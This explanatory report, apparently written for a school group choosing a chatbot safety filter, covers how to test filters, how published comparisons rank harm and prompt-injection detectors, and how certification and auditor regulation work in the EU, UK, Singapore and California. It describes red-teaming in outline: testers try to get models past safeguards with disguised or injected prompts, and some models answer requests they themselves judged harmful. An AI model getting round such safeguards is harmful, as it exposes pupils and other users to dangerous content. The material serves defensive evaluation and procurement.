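The effort an attacker needs is a more useful measure than a single miss rate. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) sets out a worked argument that a developer could make about its safeguards. The developer asks testers, who may be employees, contractors or outside users, to try to get the model to fulfil a set of harmful requests. This produces a curve for each tester relating effort spent to requests fulfilled. For example, a safeguard that holds for ten minutes would not deter a bored teenager, but one that takes an expert three weeks to defeat might be enough for a school.

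The school could hire two testers for a day each, with written permission and test accounts. They would record how long it took to get a harmful answer and whether anyone at the school noticed. The longer it takes, the more time the school has to intervene. If a teacher talks to pupils after their tenth blocked attempt, most will never make a hundredth. The testers should send what they find to the filter company and nobody else.

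The AI Security Institute's guidance has five steps. The developer states the requirements, lists its safeguards, documents evidence that they work, sets a schedule for regular reassessment, and decides whether the evidence and the schedule are good enough. The safeguards include measures that keep dangerous users out and measures that keep the other safeguards effective over time. Evidence can come from attacks by testers, fixed test sets and automated attacks.

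The guidance also calls for third parties to gather some of the evidence or assess what the developer has gathered. The Institute favours publishing the final justification, with redactions if necessary. The guidance is written for developers of the most advanced models, not schools, and it sets no pass mark. But a school can reasonably ask its filter company for a similar written justification, including the assumptions about attackers.

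### Retesting after a change

The layer needs a new test after a change to its policy or threshold, just as it does after a software update. Even a change of wording can affect accuracy. Waibl and colleagues used general models as filters and compared a one-line instruction with a longer policy. With the longer text, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 93.9% to 86.1%, while the accuracy of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 74.5% to 84.5%.

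Running the old and new versions on the same messages makes small differences easier to detect. Suppose the old version missed 50 of 500 harmful messages and the new one misses 60. If each version was tested on a different set of 500, that difference could easily be due to chance. With a shared set, the school can count the messages on which the versions disagree. If the new version misses 14 that the old one caught and catches four that the old one missed, there is about a 3% chance that two equally good versions would split at least that unevenly. This is McNemar's test, which Waibl and colleagues also use to compare filters.

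A fixed set of messages becomes less useful over time, especially if the filter company sees it and trains on it. The school should keep part of the set private and add new messages each term, including any that got through the filter. *AI Insights* warns that automated tests need maintenance as the underlying systems change. A small automatic test every night would also catch changes that the vendor forgot to announce.

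### Published comparisons of filters

Published comparisons can help a school decide which products to test, but it matters who ran them. Waibl and colleagues point out that a guardrail vendor publishes the AI Guardrails Index, a comparison of 24 systems, and that the vendor's own products top most of the categories.

The Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA), a French AI safety organisation, has run two of the main independent comparisons. The earlier one, *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025), compared five marketed filters with general language models asked only whether a message was harmful. The test had 990 ordinary prompts and more than 5,000 disguised ones. The general models did better overall. LLM Guard, one of the filters, detected none of the plainly harmful questions in nine of the 11 categories, while GPT-4 detected all of those about physical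 harm.

Mariaccia and colleagues concluded that detecting misuse takes general ability, and that specialised training is a poor substitute. The comparison was somewhat unfair, though, because several of the filters were built to recognise attempts to trick a model, not plainly harmful questions. The results still give a good reason to check messages separately, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered up to 30% of the prompts it classified as harmful when asked to judge them, and Mistral Large answered more than half.

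A later comparison by Waibl and colleagues tested specialised filters only on their main task and included newer filters. None of its authors sells filters, though the work received a grant from the AI Security Institute. On plainly harmful prompts, the best specialised filters and the best general models performed about equally well, and the typical specialised filter was about five times faster. The table gives some of the results for users' questions, with 100 harmful prompts per category. "Integrity" covers cheating, plagiarism and spam.

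| System | Type | All harms detected | Physical harm | Self-harm | Integrity | False alarms | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict | Specialised | 94.9% | 98% | 91% | 88% | 0.0% | 0.19 s |
| gpt-oss-120b | General | 93.5% | 98% | 93% | 82% | 0.3% | 0.72 s |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 | Specialised | 93.1% | 98% | 81% | 83% | 0.3% | 0.19 s |
| Ministral 3B | General | 92.9% | 95% | 96% | 85% | 1.7% | 0.43 s |
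| Lakera Guard | Specialised | 89.6% | 97% | 91% | 73% | 20.3% | 0.21 s |
| Llama Guard 4 | Specialised | 70.4% | 87% | 64% | 47% | 2.0% | 0.29 s |
| ShieldGemma 2B | Specialised | 18.3% | 52% | 36% | 1% | 0.0% | 0.03 s |

Scores vary much more within the specialised group than between the best filters of each type. A buyer who knows only that a filter is "purpose-built" could end up with the one in the first row or the one in the last. Some low scores reflect narrow coverage. According to Hu, a larger version of ShieldGemma has a policy for only four types of harm.

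The choice between a specialised detector and a general model matters more when users disguise their requests. Waibl and colleagues also gave the systems harmless requests written in the form of an attack. The median specialised detector flagged 50% of them, and the median general model flagged 14%. Lakera Guard caught 95% of disguised harmful requests but also flagged 82% of the harmless ones, so it seems to react more to the disguise than to the request. Two specialised detectors did best on prompt injection. One of them, PIGuard, caught 92% of injections with a false alarm rate of 0.3%, while no general model caught more than about 69%. The general models had instructions to look for harm, not injection, so different instructions might narrow the gap.

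Newer general models mostly raised fewer false alarms but rarely caught more disguised attacks. GPT-5.4, for example, caught 86% of them, down from 91% for GPT-5.2. So a school can't assume that upgrading the model behind its filter will reduce missed attacks.

Hu's comparison supports the point that filters differ mainly in which error they make. It tested six small or medium-sized general models and four specialised filters on the same set of about 1,400 items from seven public test sets. Among the general models, Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the harmless items, while OLMo-2-7B missed 54% of the harmful ones. All four specialised filters raised fewer false alarms than the average general model, but Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of the harmful items and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%.

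Filters that do well elsewhere can fail on specialist subjects. *ExpGuard* (2026) tested filters on harmful financial, medical and legal content, using F1, a score that is high only if a filter catches most harm and raises few false alarms. The paper's new filter scored 93.3% on prompts, and the next best, WildGuard, scored 84.4%. Several widely used tools, including OpenAI's moderation service, scored below 1%. The new filter had an advantage because its developers tested it on their own messages, but that is unlikely to explain why other tools scored so close to zero. A bank or a medical school should test a general-purpose filter on its own kind of questions before buying it.

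None of these studies used messages from a school, and Waibl and colleagues' test left out long conversations and real traffic. The school could use the studies' results to choose three or four candidates that do well at detecting self-harm and violence, then run its own messages through each. CeSIA's *BELLS-O* software makes this easier because it connects about 30 filters through one interface and measures their accuracy, delay and cost in the same way.

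## Having an AI system or a protective layer certified

The school group could skip much of this testing if it could buy a filter whose miss rate an accredited certifier had confirmed. No such certificate appears to exist for chatbot filters yet. AI vendors do hold certificates, some of them hard to earn, but these certificates mostly cover how a company manages its work.

### The chain behind a certificate

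A buyer who relies on a certificate is trusting a chain with four links:

1. A standard sets requirements that someone can check.
2. A certifier examines a company or product against the standard.
3. An accreditation body checks that the certifier is competent and impartial.
4. The certificate has a stated scope, which identifies what the certifier examined.

*Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) describes how the EU accredits private certifiers. Its four authors work for Germany's accreditation body. Each EU country has a single national accreditation body, a non-profit public authority that assesses private certifiers and continues to monitor them. The national bodies also review one another.

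Accreditation covers particular activities, so a firm accredited to audit how companies are managed may not be accredited to certify software. Jacobs and colleagues list the international standards ISO/IEC 17021-1 for firms that certify management systems, ISO/IEC 17065 for firms that certify products, and ISO/IEC 17025 for testing laboratories.

If the filter company emails the school a certificate, the school can look up the certifier on the accreditation body's website to check that it is accredited for the standard on the certificate. The school should then read the certificate's scope. If the scope is "development of customer-service tools at the Dublin office" and a team in Toronto makes the filter, the certificate doesn't cover the filter.

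### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

An AI vendor's certificate is quite likely to be for ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI within an organisation. The certifier checks whether the company has an AI policy, assigns responsibilities, assesses risks, audits itself and corrects problems. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets extra rules for the certifiers, including what their auditors must know about AI and how much time an audit needs.

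Certification takes place in stages:

1. The auditors read the company's documents, including a list of the controls it has adopted and its reasons for leaving out others.
2. They visit or connect remotely, interview staff and check a sample of records.
3. The company corrects any serious failures to meet the standard, and the certifier issues a certificate, normally for three years.
4. The auditors return at least once a year for a shorter check, and carry out a fuller one before renewal.

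Suppose the filter company sets its own rule not to release any update that misses more than 25% of its test messages. An update misses 20%, a manager signs the form, and the company releases the update. The auditors pick this update as a sample, find the test report and the signature, and are satisfied, even though the number of harmful messages getting through at the school has just risen from five a day to ten.

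A competitor's filter misses only 2%, but the competitor skipped its tests before two releases because everyone was busy. The same auditors would report that it failed to follow its own procedure, even though its filter would protect the school much better than the first one.

The certificate does have some value, because a company that tests each release and investigates complaints is more likely to notice when its filter gets worse. A certified company must also keep records, so the school can ask for its release criteria and latest test results. If the company says it has neither, the school should ask what the auditors looked at.

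To certify the product's performance instead, the certifier would have a laboratory run a set of messages through a particular version of the filter and compare both error rates with limits in a published standard. The certifier would also need a rule for updates, because a filter that changes every month would change 36 times during a three-year certificate.

### Self-assessment and notified bodies in the EU

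The EU AI Act requires a conformity assessment only for high-risk systems, so a grading tool needs one, but the homework chatbot and its filter do not. Article 43 specifies who carries out the assessment. The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows how the 2026 changes affect that article.

| High-risk system | Who assesses it |
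|---|---|
| Education, employment and the other uses in points 2 to 8 of Annex III | The provider alone |
| Biometrics (point 1 of Annex III), if the provider fully applies harmonised standards or the Commission's substitute specifications | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
| Biometrics in other cases | A notified body |
| Products such as toys, lifts and medical devices (Annex I, Section A) | Whoever the product's own law requires, with the AI Act's requirements added |

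Grading is an education use, so the company that makes the grading tool assesses it without any outside body. This is the "internal control" procedure:

1. The provider checks that its quality management system, the set of procedures by which it designs, tests and monitors its products, meets Article 17.
2. It compares its technical file with the Act's requirements on matters like data, human oversight and accuracy.
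3. It checks that the way it developed the system, and its plan for monitoring the system after sale, match the file.
4. It signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE marking, and registers itself and the system in an EU database.

The technical file describes the system's purpose, design, training data and human oversight. It also contains the risk assessment, the test methods and results, and a list of the standards the provider applied. If the grading tool includes a filter, the file should explain what happens to an essay the filter blocks.

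Unlike authorities, a school normally can't demand the file, but it can use the instructions that come with the system, which must state the level of accuracy the provider tested for. A public school must also register its use of a high-risk system before that use begins.

When a notified body takes part, the procedure has more steps:

1. The provider sends one notified body its technical file and a description of its quality management system.
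2. The notified body audits the management system.
3. It examines the file and can ask for the training and test data.
4. If the provider's tests don't satisfy it, it can demand more or run its own. As a last resort it can ask for access to the model itself.
5. It issues or refuses a certificate, and audits the management system periodically afterwards.

Even this certificate may therefore rest largely on tests the provider ran. But the procedure goes further than a management audit, because notified bodies also examine technical documentation. Jacobs and colleagues report that Europe's accreditation bodies for this reason recommend the product standard, ISO/IEC 17065, for notified bodies doing this work. The recommendation is not legally binding.

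A certificate lasts at most four years for Annex III systems and five for products under Annex I. The provider needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". If a system keeps learning after sale, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial. A notified body can suspend or withdraw a certificate. It must also tell the other notified bodies when it refuses to issue one, which makes it harder for a provider to apply to one body after another until one agrees.

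Jacobs and colleagues, who wrote before the 2026 amendments became law, found that many product laws allow assessments that don't cover the quality management system. The amended Article 43(3) closes much of this gap by adding an assessment of that system to the product's usual procedure. Their other criticism still applies. If a product's own law doesn't require a third-party assessment, an AI safety component inside the product is not high-risk under Annex I, even if the AI makes the product more dangerous.

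The toy maker from the earlier example, whose doll relies on a filter, may be able to do its own assessment of the doll if toy law permits it. Under Osborne Clarke's text, it must still apply harmonised standards or substitute specifications that cover all of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The full set of standards doesn't exist yet.

A buyer can often tell from the CE marking whether an outside organization took part in the assessment. If a notified body was responsible for the assessment, its identification number follows the marking. The Commission publishes a list of these bodies and the work each one may do. The school's grading tool will carry the marking without a number because only its maker assessed it.

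Under Article 43(6), the Commission can bring education and the other self-assessed uses under the notified-body procedure. It must first consider how well self-assessment protects people and whether there are enough notified bodies, which there probably won't be for some time.

### Late standards and late notified bodies

The Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy but gives no figure. The provider of a grading tool, for example, has to decide what level is appropriate and be ready to defend its decision. Harmonised standards are meant to make this easier. A provider that follows one is presumed to meet the requirements that the standard covers, so an authority that disagrees has to show why. Providers may use other methods, but they then don't benefit from this presumption.

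According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a published standard creates the presumption of conformity only after the Commission has checked that it accurately reflects the law and listed it in the EU's Official Journal.

Work on the standards is well behind schedule. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated on 21 October 2026, the Commission requested them from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC in May 2023. The two bodies missed the first deadline of April 2025 and an extended one in August 2025. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced exceptional measures to have the main standards ready by the last quarter of 2026, including a small group to finish six of the most delayed drafts.

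By 21 October 2026, EN 18286, on quality management systems for providers of AI systems, was the only standard that had completed the process. The rest were still in development. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates its adoption to 12 July and its legal effect to 14 October, when the Commission's decision appeared in the Official Journal. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as part of a broader set of standards and applicable to every sector. A buyer who cares about miss rates will have to wait for the part of that set on accuracy and robustness, and even that may leave the figures to the provider.

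EN 18286 also makes an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate less useful as evidence of compliance with the Act. BSI's *EN 18286 and EU AI Act webinar* (2026) points out that Article 17 requires a strategy for regulatory compliance, including conformity assessment, which ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't provide. BSI sells certification and training, so it gains if companies decide they need another standard, but Article 17 does list this strategy first among the things a provider's system must contain.

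Outsiders have also found it hard to follow how these standards are written. On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudsman, which handles complaints about EU institutions, asked the Commission to make the process more transparent (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). This matters to schools because a technical committee's choice of accuracy measure could determine what every grading tool has to report.

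The designation of notified bodies is also late. To become a notified body, a certifier must apply to a national authority, show that it is competent and independent, and then wait while the Commission and other member states consider objections. The wait is two weeks if the certifier is accredited and two months if it relies on other evidence. Team-NB, the association of Europe's medical-device notified bodies, argues that applications can't begin until the EU and national governments adopt further rules, which it thought might happen in early 2027. If so, few or no bodies will have completed designation under the AI Act by the end of 2026.

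The dates support Team-NB's concern, though its members also want a manageable timetable for themselves. Early 2027 would leave less than a year before the duties for biometric systems start on 2 December 2027. If the standards are late again, providers of those systems can't assess themselves and will all need a notified body at the same time.

Notified bodies that already work under the laws for medical devices and other regulated products may temporarily check the AI requirements as well, if their existing designation covered certain tests of independence and competence. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

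The delays matter less to the school, because the maker of a grading tool will assess its own tool whether or not the standards are ready. But without the standards, two makers could choose quite different accuracy measures and both declare that their tools conform, so the school would struggle to compare the tools.

### AI Verify and Singapore's assurance sandbox

Singapore has focused on helping companies test their systems. Its government launched AI Verify in 2022 as a voluntary testing framework with software that companies can run on their own computers. A company answers questions about its procedures under 11 principles, such as transparency and human oversight, and attaches evidence. The software runs technical tests of fairness, robustness and explainability, and produces a report. AI Verify sets no pass mark, and its makers do not claim that a tested system is free from risk or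 bias.

The original technical tests suited models that sort or predict, such as one that scores loan applications. A companion tool, Project Moonshot, tests language models by sending them sets of questions and helps people attack them by hand. The school could use it to send its own test messages through the filter and chatbot together, but would still have to choose the messages and decide how many misses to accept.

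In 2025 the AI Verify Foundation, the non-profit that looks after these tools, tried out independent testing on real applications. Its Global AI Assurance Pilot matched 17 organisations that used generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. The report of May 2025 drew four main lessons:

- **The risks depend on the setting.** Testers had to work out with each organisation which failures mattered, because general benchmarks often didn't address them.
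- **Suitable test data rarely exists.** Teams usually had to create it, including examples of rare but serious situations.
- **The final answer is often not enough.** Testing the steps inside an application helps to locate a fault.
- **Language models can help to judge results, but they need care.** People have to write their instructions well and check their verdicts.

The third lesson is especially useful for a school that gets its chatbot and its filter from different suppliers. Suppose the chatbot refuses 90% of harmful requests and the filter catches none of them. If the school records only whether a pupil received a harmful answer, it could fail to notice that the filter doesn't work. Recording the filter's verdict separately would reveal the fault before the developer changes the chatbot and its refusals become less reliable.

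The pilot provides much less evidence about how safe such applications are. The organisations volunteered, each test was different, and the lessons are mainly about how to test. They don't include a failure rate that a buyer could apply to another product.

In July 2025, Singapore opened an ongoing Global AI Assurance Sandbox, which also covers AI agents and risks such as data leaks and prompt injection. The sandbox is a supervised trial, and taking part doesn't earn a product an accredited certificate. A vendor is overstating if it says Singapore has "approved" its filter because it joined the sandbox. The school should ask for the test report instead.

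### AIUC-1 and insurance for AI agents

AIUC-1 is a private standard that comes closer to testing a product. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American start-up, created it for AI agents and links it to insurance against harm the agents cause. AIUC markets it as the first standard of its kind, but whether that is true depends on the definition of "standard". Its requirements fall under six headings: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society.

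An auditor checks whether a company has the required policies and technical controls. The certificate lasts a year, and the company must also have outside specialists test the agent at least every three months. The testers try to make the agent produce harmful or false answers, go beyond its task, or misuse its tools, and they write prompts designed to get around its safeguards. A school would learn more from these tests than from an ISO/IEC 42001 audit, because the testers try to make the product fail.

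However, the company that wrote the standard also approves the auditors, so a buyer doesn't get the separate check that a national accreditation body provides. The standard also sets no common maximum miss rate, so two certified agents may differ greatly in how often they give harmful answers, and the buyer needs the test results as well as the certificate.

Vendors may advertise the number of tests instead. If 5,000 simulated attacks are 50 ideas with 100 rewordings each, they may provide little more evidence than 50 tests.

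The link to insurance is the most interesting part of the scheme, because an insurer that has to pay when an agent causes harm loses money if its tests are too easy. AIUC compares this to fire safety, where American insurers paid for the testing of electrical products and Underwriters Laboratories grew out of that work. The argument is reasonable, but AIUC also earns more when more companies buy certificates and policies. The argument would be more convincing if several years of published claims showed that certified agents cause fewer losses.

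An insurance policy also protects whoever it names, usually the company that sells the agent, up to a limit and with exclusions. It pays only after harm has occurred. Before the school counts the policy as an advantage, the school should ask whether it covers injury to a pupil after the filter misses a threat. A policy that covers only a customer's financial losses from a wrong answer would not help an injured pupil.

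AIUC-1 is for agents, so an audit would normally cover the filter as one of an agent's controls. If the chatbot was certified with the developer's own filter, the certificate wouldn't show how the chatbot works with the filter the school has bought.

### What a buyer can get instead

Accreditation bodies, certifiers and laboratories already exist, but no generally accepted standard defines the harmful messages, sets out how to test a filter on them, and limits both the harmful messages it misses and the harmless ones it blocks. Without such a standard, an accredited certifier has no basis for certifying a filter's performance.

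Age checks show that the rest of the certification chain can follow once ISO/IEC has published a standard. A standard for chatbot filters is harder to write, because people agree more easily on a user's date of birth than on whether a joke about a fight is a threat. It could begin with harms that people agree on more, such as instructions for making weapons.

Until then, a buyer has to put together other kinds of evidence.

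| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from an accredited certifier | The company manages its AI work as the standard requires | How much the filter catches |
| Test report from a laboratory with accreditation for that test | The results for one version on one set of messages | Results on pupils' messages, or after an update |
| CE marking on a high-risk system | The provider accepts responsibility for meeting the Act | Any outside check, unless a notified body's number follows |
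| AIUC-1 certificate | Outsiders regularly test the agent and an auditor checks its controls | That the filter meets a common limit on errors |
| Published comparison by independent researchers | How filters rank on the same messages | How they would rank at this school |
| The school's own test | Performance on messages like its pupils' | Rare failures, and attacks that nobody tried |

The laboratory report is the closest thing to a performance certificate, provided that the laboratory's accreditation covers this kind of test. A laboratory accredited to test electrical equipment may not be accredited to test language models. The report should give the filter's version and settings, identify who chose the test messages, and list misses and false alarms for each type of harm. If the filter company supplied the messages, a good result shows only that the filter works well on examples from its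 maker.

One school group may find such a test expensive, but several could share the cost. If a laboratory charged £30,000 to test five filters on a common set of messages, thirty school groups would pay £1,000 each. They could keep the messages secret from the vendors, agree on a maximum miss rate and repeat the test every year. Each group would still need its own smaller test, because its chatbot, settings and pupils differ from the others'.

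In its invitation to vendors, the school group should make the test results a condition of purchase and treat an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate as a point in a vendor's favour. If it required the certificate instead, it could exclude a small company that has an excellent filter but can't afford an audit, and buy a well-documented filter that misses 20% of harmful messages.

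## Choosing an auditor who is competent and independent

The school group wants to choose its filter based on test results, so it needs someone to run the test. It may also want an audit of the filter company, to find out whether staff investigate complaints and test each update. Many firms sell both services, but no British law reserves the title of AI auditor for people who have proved their competence. The school group therefore has to judge the auditor itself.

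| Subject | What to ask | A bad sign |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | Who will do the work, and have they tested a filter before? | The firm names its partners but not its testers |
| Access | Which software version, logs and staff will you have access to? | The filter company picks all the evidence |
| Past work | Have you built, advised on or sold any part of this product? | The firm wrote the filter's policy last year |
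| Payment | Who pays, and does the fee or the next contract depend on the result? | A bonus if the product passes |
| Report | Who gets the full version, and who can cut it? | The filter company decides what the school reads |
| Discipline | Who could stop you from working if you did this badly? | Nobody |

An auditor's skill is hard to check, partly because testing a filter and auditing a company are different jobs. The UK government and the Alan Turing Institute studied what AI auditors need to know. All need to understand AI risks, the relevant law and the sector they work in. Those who audit how a company is run rely more on skills such as leadership and strategy, while those who assess the technology need deeper knowledge of complex AI systems. The study found no clear route into the work. Firms mostly train their own staff, because outside courses are expensive and often not very practical.

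A training certificate is therefore weak evidence, and the school may learn more by asking a technical question, such as how the auditor would estimate the filter's miss rate in live use. An auditor who offers to read 1,000 random messages hasn't understood how rare misses are.

The access an auditor needs depends on the job. The UK government lists five kinds of information: the system's intended limits, its inputs and outputs, its algorithm and parameters, the arrangements for monitoring and changing it, and documents on how the company manages it. An auditor measuring a miss rate needs little more than an account on the filter with the school's settings, while one checking whether the company tests its updates needs the change records and interviews with engineers.

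Companies often withhold such information, some to protect trade secrets and others because they don't know what an auditor needs and fear sharing too much. The UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined have piloted one technical remedy, a secure enclave. This is a protected computing environment where evaluators can examine a system without exposing confidential material.

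### Britain's plan for a profession

The UK government's 2025 roadmap for third-party assurance says the quality of what British firms sell is unclear. It counts 524 companies in the market, with about 12,500 employees and £1.01 billion of value added in 2024. It also estimates that there are 161 UK-based assurance firms, and describes third-party providers as a fairly small part of the market. Probably far fewer than 524 firms could independently check a school's filter.

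The roadmap forecasts a market of £18.8 billion by 2035 if the country removes barriers to adopting AI. The market would have to grow about 30% a year for eleven years to reach that size. More firms would give schools more choice, but a market that grows this fast will contain many firms with no track record.

Existing credentials don't help much in choosing an auditor. The government found certificates for AI assurance skills, but their quality was hard to establish and none came from a UKAS-accredited organisation. It also cites a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that up to 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm.

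The government considered three ways to raise quality: certifying or registering individual professionals, certifying the processes they use, such as a test for bias, and accrediting whole firms. A registered professional would give the school a named person with proven skills. If two firms used the same certified process, the school could compare their results more easily. An outside body would have checked an accredited firm's competence and impartiality.

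The roadmap starts with professionals, mainly because the market isn't ready to accredit firms or certify processes. Standards for AI assurance are few and new, so an accreditation body has little to assess firms against. Certifying a process can also take a long time. The government cites the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of IT products. Many firms stayed out because of the cost, and approval took six months to a year on average. Methods for testing chatbots could easily change in that time.

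This order is sensible, but personal credentials protect least against commercial pressure. A well-qualified tester can still have a manager who wants the client to renew. A code of ethics gives the tester a reason to resist that pressure, provided their professional body can expel people who break the code.

The government gave the work to a consortium of professional bodies and organisations from the UK's quality infrastructure (standards, testing and accreditation). In its first year, the consortium was to write a voluntary code of ethics, develop a skills framework, and map the information that different kinds of assurance require. Professional certification or registration would come later, perhaps starting with auditors because auditing is more mature than the rest of the field. A voluntary code binds only those who sign up to it. If an auditor cites the consortium's work as a credential,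 the school should ask what the auditor had to prove to get it and who can withdraw it.

The roadmap also announced an £11 million fund for new assurance methods. The fund could improve auditors' tools but gives nobody the power to discipline auditors, so for now a British school's best protection against a bad one is its own contract. In November 2026, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, still listed independent verification of safety claims among the gaps in how the UK deals with AI.

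### California's register of auditors

On 9 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* describes them as the first in any US state to regulate who may audit AI.

The first law, AB 1405, creates a public register. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs to comply with state law.

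This definition leaves out a lot of useful work. If a California school hired a laboratory to count the threats its filter misses, the laboratory probably wouldn't have to register, unless a state law required the filter. A child-safety audit of a companion chatbot (one designed to act as a friend) would more likely fall under the definition. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* reports that another new law, SB 1119, requires the chatbot's operator to have such an audit.

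To register, an auditor gives the state its contact details, its certifications, a list of the laws it audits against and a description of its services. It must also submit its standard operating procedure, which has to list the standards it applies and explain the basis for any claims about its methods' accuracy. The auditor may redact trade secrets. The law does not require auditors to pass an exam to register, and the state must say prominently that registration is not an endorsement. A buyer can still learn something from the operating procedure, because an auditor with no real method will struggle to write one.

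The law's conflict rules are stricter:

- An auditor can't take a job if a financial, business, employment or other relationship would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. A reasonable audit fee doesn't count as such a relationship by itself.
- It can't evaluate its own work, including a control that it designed or operated for the client.
- The people doing the audit can't look for or accept a job with the client while they are working on it.
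- The auditor can't assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the client with material responsibility for the subject of the audit.

A consultancy that set the thresholds for the filter company's classifier last spring couldn't audit those thresholds. It might be able to audit how the company stores pupils' messages, unless the earlier contract was large enough to affect its judgement.

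The rule on jobs is weaker than in an earlier version of the bill, which would have barred auditors from working for a client for 12 months after the audit. The final law lets an auditor apply for a job with the client right after signing the report, so an auditor who hopes to do that has a reason to write a favorable report.

The audit report must cover the audit's scope, the results with supporting evidence, and reasonable fixes for each deficiency. The auditor must also state whether the company followed its own safety protocols, as far as these fall within the audit's scope, and list anything within the scope that it did not assess and any material gaps in the access it got. This last requirement could be the most useful to a reader, because if the filter company refused to release its change records, a report that didn't mention the refusal might look like a clean result.

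However, the auditor only has to give the report to the company it audited. AB 1405 does not entitle customers to a copy, so a school would have to ask for one in its contract. It should ask for the complete report, because a company writing its own summary could leave out the list of gaps.

The disciplinary process starts with a complaint. The state must set up a way for people to report auditors' misconduct online, and auditors can't retaliate against employees who use it. If the state finds a violation, it can remove the auditor from the register after giving the auditor a chance to fix the problem or contest the decision. It can also refer the case to the Attorney General. Licensed accountants can meet the law's independence and reporting rules by following their own profession's standards, and the California Board of Accountancy investigates complaints about them. The board has long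 experience with conflicts of interest but may find it harder to judge the quality of an accountant's 300 test messages.

### The voluntary tier

The second law, SB 813, lets the state designate auditors that have shown expertise in assessing AI risks as independent verification organizations (IVOs). According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), applying for the designation and hiring an IVO are both voluntary.

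| | Registered auditor (AB 1405) | IVO (SB 813) |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs the status | Anyone who sells covered AI audits, from 2029 | Nobody |
| How it shows skill | Submits its procedures and must use competent staff | Submits its qualifications and methods for the state to judge |
| Who may pay it | The company it audits, at a reasonable rate | The company it assesses, at a reasonable market rate |
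| What it reports | Audit findings, to the company | Its methods, funding and governance, yearly to the state |
| What it can lose | Its place on the register | Its designation |

An IVO may not accept a payment that depends on what it finds. This rules out a bonus for a passing result, but not an informal understanding that an auditor with favorable findings will get next year's contract. SB 813 addresses this only generally, by requiring the state to consider whether an applicant manages conflicts of interest and is free from the control of the companies it assesses.

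The final law also does less than its drafts would have. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of the June version, describes a seven-member commission that would have written two sets of standards for AI systems, one for minimum compliance with state law and one to identify systems that do substantially better. The final law has no commission. Instead, a state agency identifies existing standards, and each applicant proposes its own benchmarks and methods. Two IVOs could therefore test the same filter in different ways, with no maximum miss rate set by the state.

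SB 813 also gives companies a reason to volunteer for an audit. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that the company had an audit to a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. According to Mondaq's summary of the two laws, the phrase is unclear, but courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor.

The phrase doesn't specify which side the audit helps. Suppose an auditor tells the filter company that its classifier misses most threats in Spanish, the company does nothing, and a pupil is hurt after a threat in Spanish gets through. The pupil's lawyers would want that report in court at least as much as the company would. A company benefits most from an audit if it fixes the problems the auditor finds.

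### Two dates for one register

Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom told the agency in charge of both to move faster. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) requires the agency to publish the application rules and criteria for IVOs by 1 May 2027 and open the auditor register by 1 December 2027. The laws had allowed until January 2028 and January 2029. Summaries of the order disagree about the register deadline, and Mondaq's gives both 1 May and 1 December 2027.

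The order doesn't change when registration becomes compulsory. For 13 months after the register opens, unregistered firms can still sell covered audits. During that time, a buyer who cares about AB 1405's conflict rules can hire a registered auditor or write the same rules into the contract.

### The November recommendations

The order also asked for advice on stronger laws. The same agency produced the resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, which Newsom released on 18 November 2026. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) lists the four outside experts who advised on it, including Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office.

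Much of the report concerns the developers of the most capable models, but some of its recommendations would change who may audit and how. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* describes a recommendation that the state license IVOs and revoke the licences of those that lack independence or technical skill. The report also recommends that the state consider assigning auditors to evaluations itself, so that AI companies would no longer choose them. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* adds that IVOs would have to give state regulators unredacted findings.

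Licensing would give auditors more to lose from discipline. An IVO that loses its designation under SB 813 loses only a title and can still sell audits if it stays on the register. If the law required developers to use a licensed IVO, an auditor that lost its licence would also lose most of that business. Sending unredacted findings to the state would also fill a gap in AB 1405, which leaves the report with the company.

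One recommendation could create a new conflict of interest. CalMatters reports that the experts want a surcharge on auditors' fees to help fund CalCompute, a public cloud-computing project. If the state also assigned the auditors, it would raise more money by assigning expensive ones. The sums might be small, but funding the project another way would be simpler.

None of these proposals is law yet. The legislature returns on 7 December 2026, and Wiblin notes in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has pledged to follow through. SB 813 changed a lot between June and September, so auditors shouldn't plan around the details.

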